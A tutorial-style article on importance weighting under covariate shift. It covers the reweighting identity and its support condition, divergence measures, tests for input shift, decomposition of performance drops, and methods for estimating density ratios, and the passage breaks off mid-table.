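# Importance weighting for covariate shift and its limits under large changes in the inputs

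## What covariate shift is and how reweighting corrects for it

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a predictive model's inputs between training and use, while the relation between input and label stays the same. ("Covariate" means an input variable in statistics.) The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies the error on each training example by how common its input is in use divided by how common it was in the training data. Training examples therefore count more if their inputs are more common in use than they were in training, and less if they are rarer.

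Covariate shift is common because the data that are easy to label often come from a different setting than the one where the model is used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night, when contrast and brightness differ. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) discusses credit scoring, where a lender knows which of its accepted customers defaulted but has no such record for the applicants it rejected. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) lists other applications, including spam filtering, speaker identification and brain-computer interfaces.

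### The assumption

A model h takes an input x and returns a prediction h(x). The loss, ℓ(h(x), y), measures how far the prediction is from the true label y. For a classifier, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model is its expected loss over some distribution of inputs and labels, so with this loss the risk is the error rate. The distribution is unknown, so in practice we estimate the risk by averaging the loss over a sample of n labelled examples. Kimura and Hino (2024) show in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that this average is an unbiased estimate of the risk if the examples are drawn independently from that distribution and the model is fixed in advance. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss.

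Now let there be two distributions. The source distribution, with input density p(x), supplied the labelled training sample. The target distribution, with input density q(x), is the one on which people will use the model. An average over the training sample still estimates a risk, but it is the source risk, and the practitioner wants the target risk. Covariate shift is the pair of conditions

p(x) ≠ q(x) and p(y | x) = q(y | x).

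Under covariate shift, for example, two hospitals may see very different patients, but a patient with a given set of measurements has the same chance of disease in both. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays fixed. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so the correct label for a given input changes.

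Real changes may not fit these divisions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of covariate shift and label shift to their being intuitive and easy to compute with, and it reports the criticism that neither alone suffices for common adaptation tasks. The paper studies a wider class of shifts in which the two occur one after the other.

### The reweighting identity

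Define the importance weight as w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Importance weighting rests on the fact that the target risk equals the source expectation of the weighted loss:

E_q[ℓ(h(x), y)] = E_p[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)].

Kimura and Hino derive it in four lines. With p for the source and q for the target, the argument runs as follows.

1. Write out the right-hand side as an integral, splitting the source distribution into the density of the input and the distribution of the label given the input: ∬ w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) p(x) p(y | x) dx dy.
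2. Put q(x)/p(x) in place of w(x) and cancel p(x). What remains is ∬ ℓ(h(x), y) q(x) p(y | x) dx dy. The cancellation is legitimate only where p(x) is above zero, so it needs the support condition: every input that can occur in the target must be able to occur in the source.
3. Put q(y | x) in place of p(y | x), which the covariate-shift assumption permits. The result, ∬ ℓ(h(x), y) q(x) q(y | x) dx dy, is the target risk.

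If the support condition fails, the reweighted source expectation omits the part of the target where p(x) = 0, without any visible error in the algebra. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on simulation methods, gives the weakest form of the condition: the sampling density must be positive wherever the product of the other density and the quantity being averaged is nonzero. The omission would therefore not matter for a model that made no errors in the omitted region. But training compares many models whose errors cannot be observed without labels in that region, so the safe requirement is p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0.

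Mathematicians call the general version of this requirement absolute continuity of the target with respect to the source. *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (2026) combines it with the assumption of a fixed conditional to rewrite target expectations as weighted source expectations. For inputs that never occur in the source, the source has no distribution of labels given the input, so it is meaningless to say that this distribution "stayed the same" there. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that when supports do not match, the usual measure of change in the input-label relation is ill-defined and cannot be estimated.

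In practice, a weighted average over the training sample, (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), replaces the expectation. With the true weights, it is an unbiased estimate of the target risk for a model fixed in advance. Importance-weighted training chooses the model that minimizes this average. The method is appealing largely because the weights depend only on the inputs, so unlabelled target inputs are in principle enough to make the correction, without any target labels.

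### Two age groups

Suppose that the only input is a person's age group. The source is 90% young and 10% old, the target is half and half, and the model errs on 2% of the young and 20% of the old. The error rates are then

- source: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%
- target: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

A test on held-out source data would put the error at about a third of its true value in use. The weights that correct for this are 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for the young and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the old. In a source sample of 900 young people and 100 old people, the model makes 18 errors on the young and 20 on the old. The unweighted error rate is 38/1,000, or 3.8%, and weighting the errors raises it to (18 × 0.556 + 20 × 5)/1,000, or 11%.

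The same example shows how the estimate can fail when an assumption is violated. Suppose the input-label relation changes for old people, so that the model errs on 30% of them in the target. The true target error is now 16%, but the weighted estimate is still 11% because the source errors and the weights have not changed. Suppose instead that the relation stays the same but the source contains no old people. Every training example then has weight 0.5/1 = 0.5, and the weighted error is 1%, although the true error is 11%. The mean weight can reveal this second failure. When the support condition holds, the source mean of the weights is exactly 1, because E_p[w(x)] is the integral of q(x); here it is 0.5. But many practitioners rescale the weights to average 1, which removes this warning and raises the estimate only to 2%.

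### Measuring the distance between source and target

The weights also supply a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. If source and target coincide, every weight is 1. The further they diverge, the more the weights spread out, and the obvious summary of that spread is their variance under the source:

χ² = E_p[(w(x) − 1)²] = E_p[w(x)²] − 1.

This quantity is the chi-square divergence of the target from the source. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, is the mean log weight under the target, E_q[ln w(x)], which equals E_p[w(x) ln w(x)]. *On Relations Between the Relative entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020) treats both as members of a family of divergences, each the mean of a function of the density ratio. The function is a square for the chi-square and t ln t for KL, and this difference matters a good deal when some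 weights are large. In the figures below, the target stays half young and half old while old people become scarcer in the source.

| Old people in the source | Weight on an old person | Chi-square divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1.78 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 50 | 24.3 | 1.61 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 249 | 2.76 |

Each time the old become ten times scarcer, the chi-square grows about tenfold, while KL rises by a little over one.

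The second-order Rényi divergence is a third measure that appears often in the theory of importance weighting. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that it equals ln(1 + χ²), so it carries the same information as the chi-square, and that it is always at least KL and at most the chi-square. Cortes and colleagues work with its exponential, which is the mean squared weight. Subtracting 1 from that gives the variance of the weights. Their paper uses P for the target and Q for the source.

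van Erven and Harremoës give a small example that corresponds exactly to the source without old people. One distribution is half and half, the other puts all its probability on the first outcome. The Rényi divergence of the first from the second is infinite, as it should be when the support condition fails. Yet if one averages the squared weight over the second distribution only, the answer is a harmless-looking 1/4. A calculation over training examples is an average of that second sort, so it can return a small number when the true divergence is infinite.

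### Where the method came from

Survey statisticians used the central idea long before machine learning researchers did. When a survey is more likely to reach some people than others, the estimator that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 divides each person's answer by that person's probability of selection. Bayes' rule connects this to the density ratio. Let s = 1 mean that a person is in the sample, and suppose selection depends only on the input. The density of inputs among the selected is p(x) = q(x) P(s = 1 | x) / P(s = 1), so w(x) = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x). Kimura and Hino give this formula in their discussion of sample selection bias and credit it to Zadrozny's 2004 work. If a population has equal numbers of young and old people, a survey that reaches 18% of the young and 2% of the old reaches 10% overall, and the formula again gives the weights 10/18 = 0.556 and 10/2 = 5. Importance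 sampling, which Kahn and Harris among others developed for particle simulations around 1950, uses the same identity. The simulation deliberately samples a rare but important region more often, and the weights then correct for the oversampling.

Someone running a simulation can change the sampling distribution if the weights are too uneven, but under covariate shift the source data already exist, and there is usually no better source to draw from. Owen describes a simulation of a ten-task software project, used to estimate the probability that the work takes more than 70 days. He first stretched the duration of every task fourfold, and a single draw out of 10,000 carried 43% of the total weight. He then stretched only the four tasks that determine the finishing date, and the estimate became stable.

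The term "covariate shift" comes from Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* credits Shimodaira with introducing the assumption. He fits a parametric model by maximum likelihood, but multiplies each observation's log-likelihood by a weight before summing. This is importance-weighted training with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. For a misspecified model (one whose family does not contain the true input-label relation), he derives the density ratio as the best weight in large samples. He obtains this weight from the importance-sampling identity and notes that the resulting estimator was already in use for sample surveys.

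### Two limits

Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues brought the method into the discussion of AI accidents with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda with a chapter on changes in the input distribution. They assume plenty of labelled data from training and little or none from deployment. They want a model that often does well on the new distribution and gives some indication when it is doing badly. They note that a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings tends to do poorly on noisy ones and to be confident in its mistakes. They present importance weighting as a way to estimate performance on the new distribution and to retrain for it, and they name two limits.

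One is variance, which they describe as very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close. In the age-group sample of 1,000, each error on an old person adds half a percentage point to the weighted estimate. Chance alone would move the count of 20 such errors by about 4 in either direction, and the estimate by 2 points. (The effective sample size, the number of unweighted target examples that would give about the same precision, is roughly 360.) If old people make up 0.1% of the source, a sample of 1,000 contains about one of them, with a weight of 500. With exactly one, the estimate is near 1% if the model gets that person right and near 51% if it does not. Over many such samples, these figures average to the correct 11%, so the estimate is still unbiased, but no single sample gives a usable answer.

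With two groups, the variance stays finite as long as the source contains any old people. With continuous inputs, it can be infinite even when the support condition holds. Owen warns against pairing a target that follows Student's t distribution with a normal source. The tails of the t distribution fall off much more slowly, so the weights grow without limit and their mean square diverges. This happens even with a t distribution that looks almost normal on a plot, so the source and target have to be close in the chi-square sense, which comparing histograms by eye does not establish.

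The other limit is that the covariate-shift assumption is, according to Amodei and colleagues, very strong and untestable. They consider its untestability more worrying for safety, because a system can then fail with no outward sign. The rise in error on old people from 20% to 30% is such a failure, because the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target inputs look the same with or without it. They point out that other assumptions about what stays constant are often easier to test. For example, if the distribution of inputs within each label stays fixed, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source's classes, which unlabelled data can disprove. This approach requires a model of how the inputs arise, however, and they consider such models even more fragile when misspecified. "Untestable" is accurate for the setting they describe when there are no target labels at all. With some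 labelled target examples, a practitioner can gather evidence on the assumption by comparing the model's errors on similar inputs in the two distributions.

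## Checking that only the inputs have changed

A practitioner with labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs can test whether the inputs differ, but not whether the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same. Support for that second part of the covariate-shift assumption has to come from knowledge of how the data arose or from some target labels.

### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

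A two-sample test assesses whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists several that researchers use to detect shifts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between a single variable's cumulative distributions in the two samples. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the two samples' averages for many functions of the input and takes the largest difference. With a rich enough class of functions, it can detect a change in the correlation between age and income even if neither variable's own distribution has changed.

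A classifier can also test whether the inputs have changed. The practitioner pools the two samples, labels each input with its origin, trains a classifier to predict the origin, and measures its accuracy on held-out inputs. If the samples are of equal size and p = q, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. In the earlier age-group example, the source is 90% young and the target is half young, so the best rule is to guess "source" for the young and "target" for the old. This rule is right for 90% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs, or 70% overall. If p = q, the accuracy on 200 held-out inputs has a standard deviation of only about 3.5 points, so 70% would be clear evidence of a difference. The classifier also helps identify which features have changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained one to separate people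 aged 25 or under from the general population, and age was its most important feature.

With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to affect the model. Singh and colleagues warn that alarms about negligible shifts lead people to ignore alarms.

A test that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs cannot detect a change in the relation between input and label, because such a change affects neither. If the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the relation is unchanged, it will also give an alarm 5% of the time when the relation has changed completely. Amodei and colleagues warned of this silent failure.

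### When the assumption is credible

The best case is a source sample that someone selected from the target population using only recorded inputs. With s = 1 for a selected person, as before, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1 | x).

The source and target relations agree when the fraction equals 1. This happens when people with the same recorded inputs have the same chance of selection, whatever their label.

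Statisticians know this condition from the study of missing data, with the labels of unselected people as the missing values. Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, set out the standard terms. Data are "missing completely at random" if every case has the same chance of being missing, "missing at random" if that chance depends only on values the analyst has observed, and "missing not at random" otherwise. They also prove that the reweighting identity carries over to data missing at random, provided that the support condition holds. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, point out that the same structure underlies the assumption in causal inference that treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes among people with the same recorded characteristics.

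Lang and colleagues give drug screening, college admissions and hiring as examples of covariate shift. Drug screening is the most convincing, because if chemists chose the compounds by their sequence or chemical properties, the analyst can record the same properties. But admissions officers and employers often interview people, and an interview can reveal things that are never recorded.

The lender from the previous section has the same problem. Suppose 20% of a group of applicants with identical recorded inputs would default. A loan officer meets them in person and accepts 90% of those who would repay and 60% of those who would default. Among the accepted customers, the default rate is 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 14%. Weighting the accepted customers to resemble all applicants leaves this figure at 14%, because everyone in the group has the same recorded inputs and so gets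 the same weight.

The assumption is also more plausible when the inputs cause the label through a process that works the same way in both settings, as when an annotator looks at a photograph and writes down what it contains. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason to expect few changes in the relation between inputs and labels in computer vision, unless the labels are very noisy. They add that pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed to predict the label.

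Covariate shift assumes that the probability of the label given the inputs stays the same. When the label causes the inputs, a change in how common the label is will usually break this assumption. Suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If 10% of patients have the disease, half of those who test positive have it. If 30% of patients have the disease, 79% of those who test positive have it, even though the test's error rates are the same. This is called label shift, and it needs a different correction.

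### Failure through an omitted variable

Even when the inputs do cause the label, the recorded inputs are rarely its only causes. Suppose that at some input x, the probability of a positive label is 0.1 for people without a hidden factor and 0.5 for people with it. In the source, 20% of people at this input have the factor. In the target, 60% do. The probability of a positive label given the recorded input is then

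- source: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18
- target: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34.

The hidden factor has the same effect in both places, and only its frequency differs. Because the analyst did not record the factor, this difference looks like a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

No weight on x can repair this. A weight w(x) multiplies the positive and negative examples at x by the same number, so the weighted proportion of positives is 0.18w / (0.18w + 0.82w), which is still 0.18. Weighting also gives the wrong estimate of performance. A model that predicts 0.18 at this input has an expected squared error of 0.148 in the source, and weighting gives the same estimate for the target, where the true value is 0.25. If x has the same distribution in the source and target, every weight is 1 and a two-sample test on x has no difference to detect.

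Recording the hidden factor solves the problem, because the label probability given both x and the factor is the same in source and target. At this value of x, people with the factor get a relative weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and people without it get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted proportion of positives is 0.2 × 3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.34, which is correct. Whether covariate shift holds therefore depends on which inputs are recorded.

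Cai and colleagues built a real case of this kind from US census data. They deliberately left educational attainment out of a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia, then applied the model in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. When they retrained on West Virginia data with education included, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, without any new training data from Maryland.

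### Splitting a performance drop

A small labelled sample from the target makes it possible to measure how much of a performance drop comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation. Let R_p(x) be the model's expected loss at input x under the source relation, and R_q(x) its expected loss there under the target relation. Singh and colleagues give the standard two-part split, which in this notation is

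E_q[R_q] − E_p[R_p] = (E_q[R_p] − E_p[R_p]) + E_q[R_q − R_p].

The part in brackets comes from changed inputs, and the last term comes from the changed relation. The weighted source average estimates E_q[R_p], so the relation term is the actual target risk minus the weighted estimate. In the age-group example where the error on old people rises from 20% to 30%, the total error rises from 3.8% to 16%. The weighted estimate is 11%, so changed inputs account for 7.2 points of the rise and the changed relation for 5.

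This split has a weakness. R_p(x) is undefined for inputs that never occur in the source, and hard to estimate for those that rarely do. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both distributions. They define a shared distribution S whose density is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is high only where both p and q are high. The rise in loss then has three parts:

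- E_S[R_p] − E_p[R_p], the extra loss because the shared inputs are harder than the average source input
- E_S[R_q − R_p], the extra loss because the relation has changed on the shared inputs
- E_q[R_q] − E_S[R_q], the extra loss on inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source.

To estimate these, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its output into weights that make each sample resemble S. They then average the model's losses in each sample, with and without the weights, and take differences. The weight on a source example is proportional to q/(p + q), which never exceeds 1, so a rare example cannot dominate the average as it can with q/p. The method needs only enough target labels to evaluate a model, far fewer than training one would take.

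The split depends on the formula. In the age-group example, S is 79% young and 21% old, and the three parts come to 1.9, 2.1 and 8.2 points. The changed relation accounted for 5 points in the two-part split but accounts for about 2 here. The other 3 are now in the third part, because it uses the target relation throughout and old people are much more common in the target than in S. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions did not depend much on the choice of shared distribution. Even so, a large third part does not mean that the relation is unchanged on the rarer inputs.

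The labelled sample also has to be large enough. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 source examples and 100 of the 200 labelled target examples are old people. The observed rise in the error on old people, from 20% to 30%, then has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be chance. With 1,000 target labels, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points. More target labels cannot bring it below 4 points, because the source still has only 100 old people.

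Each part has a different remedy, and Cai and colleagues tested two of them on the employment task. When the training sample over-represented people aged 25 or under but still included all ages, the first part was larger than when the sample included only that group, and refitting on reweighted data raised target accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the sample included only people aged 25 or under, the third part dominated. There were no older people to reweight, so the remedy was to collect data on them, and a model trained on all ages reached 73%, compared with 66% for the original. For a large relation term, as in the Maryland case, they recommend looking for a missing input or labelling new target data.

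Cai and colleagues also used the split to explain why a popular adaptation method, the domain-adversarial neural network, failed on satellite images. Such a network learns internal features that make source and target hard to tell apart. They trained it on images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. The network reduced the loss due to changed features, but the loss due to a changed relation between features and label grew, and it did no better on the target than ordinary training. Passing a two-sample test on features that a network has learned to align is therefore poor evidence that a model will transfer.

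Averages can also hide a changed relation. In a target population that is half young and half old, if the error rose by 4 points on young people and fell by 4 on old people, the relation term in the two-part split would be zero. Singh and colleagues therefore test whether changed inputs cause more than a tolerated loss in any sufficiently large subgroup, and separately whether a changed relation does. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the tolerated loss in advance. If a test finds such a subgroup, a second stage looks for a few variables that could explain the loss. It keeps any variable that the test fails to reject as an explanation, so a small sample can leave a long list for a person to check.

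### How often the relation changes too

Liu, Wang and colleagues used the three-part split to find out which kind of shift dominates in practice. They used five tabular data sets, in which every record has the same columns. Three came from the US census, and the tasks were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has moved house, or has public health insurance. The other two were about the severity of road accidents and the length of taxi rides. The shifts were between states, cities or years. They evaluated 22 learning methods in more than 86,000 configurations, and split the drop in accuracy for the best-performing version of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The table shows seven source-target pairs they chose to cover a wide range of shifts.

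| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi rides | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
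| Income | California, younger to older | 11.2 | 0% |

The last shift is artificial. It was made by sampling mostly younger people for the source and mostly older people for the target, because among the paper's natural settings, only the shift across years had prominent changes in the inputs.

Over the wider set of 169 pairs, Liu and colleagues attribute more than half of the drop in accuracy to a changed relation between inputs and outcome in 87.2% of cases, though their introduction gives the figure as 80%. They also describe the 169 both as all the possible pairs in their settings and as the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, so the exact base is unclear. The general finding holds despite these discrepancies, but it mainly concerns cases where a model did badly and does not show how often the relation is stable. When they trained a model on the largest demographic group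 in five widely used benchmarks and tested it on the smallest, it did almost as well as the best model for the smaller group, which suggests that the relation was much the same in both.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs explain the high figure for tabular data, and the California model supports this. The relation had changed most for college-educated people in fields such as business and education, whose jobs depend on communication. When the researchers added a census variable for English proficiency, the drop in Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. It brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so an input that restores the assumption for one target may not help with another. Labelling 250 extra target examples from the affected group also improved accuracy more than labelling 250 chosen at random. The data sets cover only economics and transport, and the researchers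 note that results might differ in other fields, such as medicine.

Later evidence from the social sciences partly supports this. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same experiments, testing 25 hypotheses in all. For each pair of sites, they used one site's data to construct a range that should contain the other site's result. The ranges that assumed covariate shift and adjusted for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology missed the result too often, even though the sites were trying to run identical experiments. They also cite a 2023 study of welfare-to-work programmes, in which differences in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

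However, Jin and colleagues dispute the conclusion that the relation must have changed more than the inputs. When they measured both changes on a standardised scale, the change in the relation was often smaller. This is compatible with the findings on performance drops, because inputs can change a great deal without affecting the outcome much. They propose using the observed change in the inputs to bound the unobserved change in the relation. Ranges built this way were reliable and much narrower than worst-case ones. They limit the claim to settings like these replications, where differences arise from many small accidents. The claim would not cover, for example, a study that recruited students followed by one that recruited only middle-aged people.

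When a model trained on tabular data from one country or market is used in another, a practitioner should expect the relation between inputs and labels to have changed until there is evidence that it has not. The assumption that only the inputs have changed is easier to defend for annotated images and text, and for samples drawn by a documented rule.

### An ordered checklist

1. Find out how each example entered the source sample. If selection used only recorded inputs, covariate shift is a reasonable working assumption. If it used an interview, an unrecorded judgement or the label itself, record the missing information or obtain target labels before relying on weights.
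2. List the likely causes of the label that the data omit, and ask whether their share could differ in the target among people with the same recorded inputs. If it could, try to add them. If the label causes the inputs and its frequency has changed, use a method for label shift.
3. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does no better than chance on a large held-out sample, there is little for weighting to correct, and any substantial drop in performance probably comes from a changed relation. If it does better, see which inputs it relies on.
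4. Look for target inputs that the classifier assigns to the target with near certainty. The source has few or no comparable examples, so make no claim about performance there without new labels.
5. Label a random sample of target inputs and compare the model's error on them with the weighted estimate from the source, both overall and in the subgroups that matter. If they agree, weighting is justified for this model and this target, up to the size of change that the sample could have detected.
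6. If they disagree by more than chance allows, split the drop into its three parts. A large first part justifies reweighting and retraining. A large relation term calls for a missing input or for target labels to train on, and a large third part calls for labels on the inputs that the source lacks.
7. If no target labels are available, report the weighted estimate as conditional on an untested assumption. Where a plausible hidden factor is known, give the range it allows. In the example above, the probability at that input could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on how common the factor is in the target.

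## Estimating the weights

The importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is a ratio of two unknown densities. A practitioner estimates it from n_s source inputs and n_t unlabelled target inputs.

### Why dividing two estimated densities does badly

The obvious approach is to estimate p from the source inputs and q from the target inputs, then divide q by p. Small errors in p can then cause large errors in the weight. If q is 0.1 and p is 0.01 at some input, the weight is 10. Underestimating q by 0.009 changes the weight to 9.1, while underestimating p by the same amount changes it to 100. Large weights also occur where p is small, so there are few source examples to estimate p from.

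Estimating a density is also hard when there are many input variables. A kernel density estimator estimates the density at a point from the number of sample points nearby. If inputs are spread evenly over a cube, a cube inside it with half the side length contains half of them in one dimension, about 0.1% in ten dimensions and about one in a million in twenty.

The ratio can be much simpler than either density. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (2007), Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues used a source with independent standard normal input variables and a target that differed only in the mean of the first variable, which they shifted from 0 to 1. The weight is then exp(x₁ − ½), however many other variables there are. With 100 source samples and 1,000 target samples, the error of the density-based weights rose sharply as the number of input variables went from 1 to 20. Methods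 that estimate the ratio directly tended to have smaller errors if they were well tuned.

The earlier sample of 900 young and 100 old people, with correct weights of 0.556 and 5, shows how these direct methods work. Suppose the target sample has 500 people from each group.

### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced, treats the weights on the source examples as unknowns and chooses them to make the weighted source sample resemble the target sample. It measures resemblance by maximum mean discrepancy, one of the two-sample statistics from the previous section. A kernel k(x, x′) scores how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where the width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With xᵢ for source inputs and x′ⱼ for target inputs, the method minimizes

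½ Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢ wₖ k(xᵢ, xₖ) − (n_s/n_t) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ).

The first term penalises large weights on source examples that lie close together. The second raises the weights of source examples with many target inputs nearby. Each weight must be between 0 and an upper limit B, and the average weight must be within a tolerance ε of 1. If the kernel is 1 for two people in the same age group and 0 otherwise, the solution gives one age group a weight of 0.556 and the other a weight of 5.

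This is a convex quadratic program, so standard software can find the global minimum. Tuning is harder, because the method gives weights only at the source inputs it was fitted to and so cannot be scored directly on held-out inputs. Choosing σ by the accuracy of the final model is circular, because under covariate shift a fair accuracy estimate needs the weights. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between sample points, but *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) finds no strong justification for it.

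### KLIEP

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues proposed the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) to solve this tuning problem. It models the weight as a function,

ŵ(x) = Σₗ αₗ φₗ(x), with every αₗ ≥ 0,

where each φₗ is a Gaussian kernel centred on a target input. The centres are target inputs because the weight is large, and so needs the most detail, where the target is dense and the source sparse. To limit the cost, they use at most 100 centres, chosen at random.

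If ŵ is a good estimate, ŵ(x)p(x) should be close to q(x). The KL divergence between them is E_q[ln(q/p)] − E_q[ln ŵ]. The first term does not depend on ŵ, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the average of ln ŵ over the target inputs. ŵp must also be a probability density, which requires the average of ŵ over the source inputs to be 1. In the age-group example, KLIEP maximizes 0.5 ln w_young + 0.5 ln w_old subject to 0.9 w_young + 0.1 w_old = 1, which again gives w_young = 0.556 and w_old = 5.

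The problem is convex, and the algorithm repeats four operations until the coefficients settle:

1. Move the coefficients a small step in the direction that raises the average of ln ŵ on the target.
2. Move them back towards the constraint on the source average.
3. Set any negative coefficient to zero.
4. Rescale the coefficients so that the source average is exactly 1.

To choose the width σ, the user sets aside part of the target sample, fits ŵ with the rest for each candidate width, and picks the width that gives the highest average of ln ŵ on the part set aside. Only the target sample is split, which is convenient because unlabelled target inputs are often plentiful.

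### Least-squares fitting

Kanamori and colleagues keep the same kernel model but fit it by squared error. They want to minimize ½E_p[(ŵ − w)²], which seems to require the unknown w. Expanding the square gives

½E_p[ŵ²] − E_p[ŵw] + ½E_p[w²].

The last term does not depend on ŵ, so it can be dropped. In the middle term, substituting w = q/p cancels the source density and leaves E_q[ŵ]. The objective is therefore ½E_p[ŵ²] − E_q[ŵ], and both expectations can be estimated by averaging over the source and target samples. Let H be the matrix of source-sample averages of φₗφₖ, and h the vector of target-sample averages of φₗ. The estimated objective is then ½αᵀHα − hᵀα.

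Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) minimizes this with non-negative coefficients and a penalty of λ times their sum. An efficient algorithm traces the solution for every λ at once, but Kanamori and colleagues found that it accumulates numerical errors. Their more practical version, unconstrained LSIF (uLSIF), drops the non-negativity condition and uses a squared penalty. The solution is then

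α = (H + λI)⁻¹h, with negative entries set to zero.

With 100 kernels, this requires solving one system of 100 linear equations. The leave-one-out score, which measures how well the fit predicts examples left out of it, also has a closed form. Trying many values of σ and λ therefore takes little compute.

The penalty λ in uLSIF shrinks the largest weights most, and these contribute most to the correction. With one basis function per age group, the estimated weights are 0.5/(0.9 + λ) for young people and 0.5/(0.1 + λ) for old people, which are correct when λ = 0. With λ = 0.1, the weight on young people falls only from 0.556 to 0.5, but the weight on old people falls from 5 to 2.5.

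### The classifier method

The classifier that tests whether the inputs have changed can also estimate the weights, provided that it outputs s(x), the probability that an input came from the target. In the pooled data, Bayes' rule gives

s(x) = n_t q(x) / (n_s p(x) + n_t q(x)).

Dividing by 1 − s(x) and rearranging gives

w(x) = (n_s/n_t) · s(x)/(1 − s(x)).

The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) derives the version for equal sample sizes, in which the first factor is 1. Among the 600 old people in the age-group samples, 500 are from the target, so s = 0.833 and the weight is 0.833/0.167 = 5. If the target sample had only 100 old and 100 young people, s would be 0.5 for the old and the odds would be 1. Multiplying by the first factor, 1,000/200, would again give a weight of 5.

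Any classifier that outputs probabilities can be used, and ordinary cross-validation can tune it. But the probabilities have to be accurate. Among inputs with s = 0.9, 90% should come from the target. A classifier can correctly identify which sample is more likely at every input and still give poor weights if its probabilities are inaccurate.

### How the methods compare

All four methods fit a ratio by comparing averages over the two samples. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori developed a framework that includes them as special cases. *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. Each method minimizes the source average of a Bregman divergence between the true and the estimated weight. A Bregman divergence is the gap, at one point, between a convex function and its tangent drawn at another point. The convex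 function is quadratic for kernel mean matching and LSIF, t ln t − t for KLIEP, and t ln t − (t + 1) ln(t + 1) for logistic regression.

The choice of function determines how much each error counts. If the true weight is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, the squared, KLIEP and logistic penalties are about 0.005, 0.005 and 0.002. If the true weight is 100 and the estimate is 110, they are 50, 0.47 and 0.004. Errors in the largest weights dominate the squared loss, while the logistic loss barely penalizes them.

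Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared several methods on nine benchmark data sets with 7 to 21 inputs. They used 100 labelled source examples and 500 target inputs, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The last column of the table below gives the final model's average error on the target, relative to training without weights.

| Method | Computation | Tuning | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
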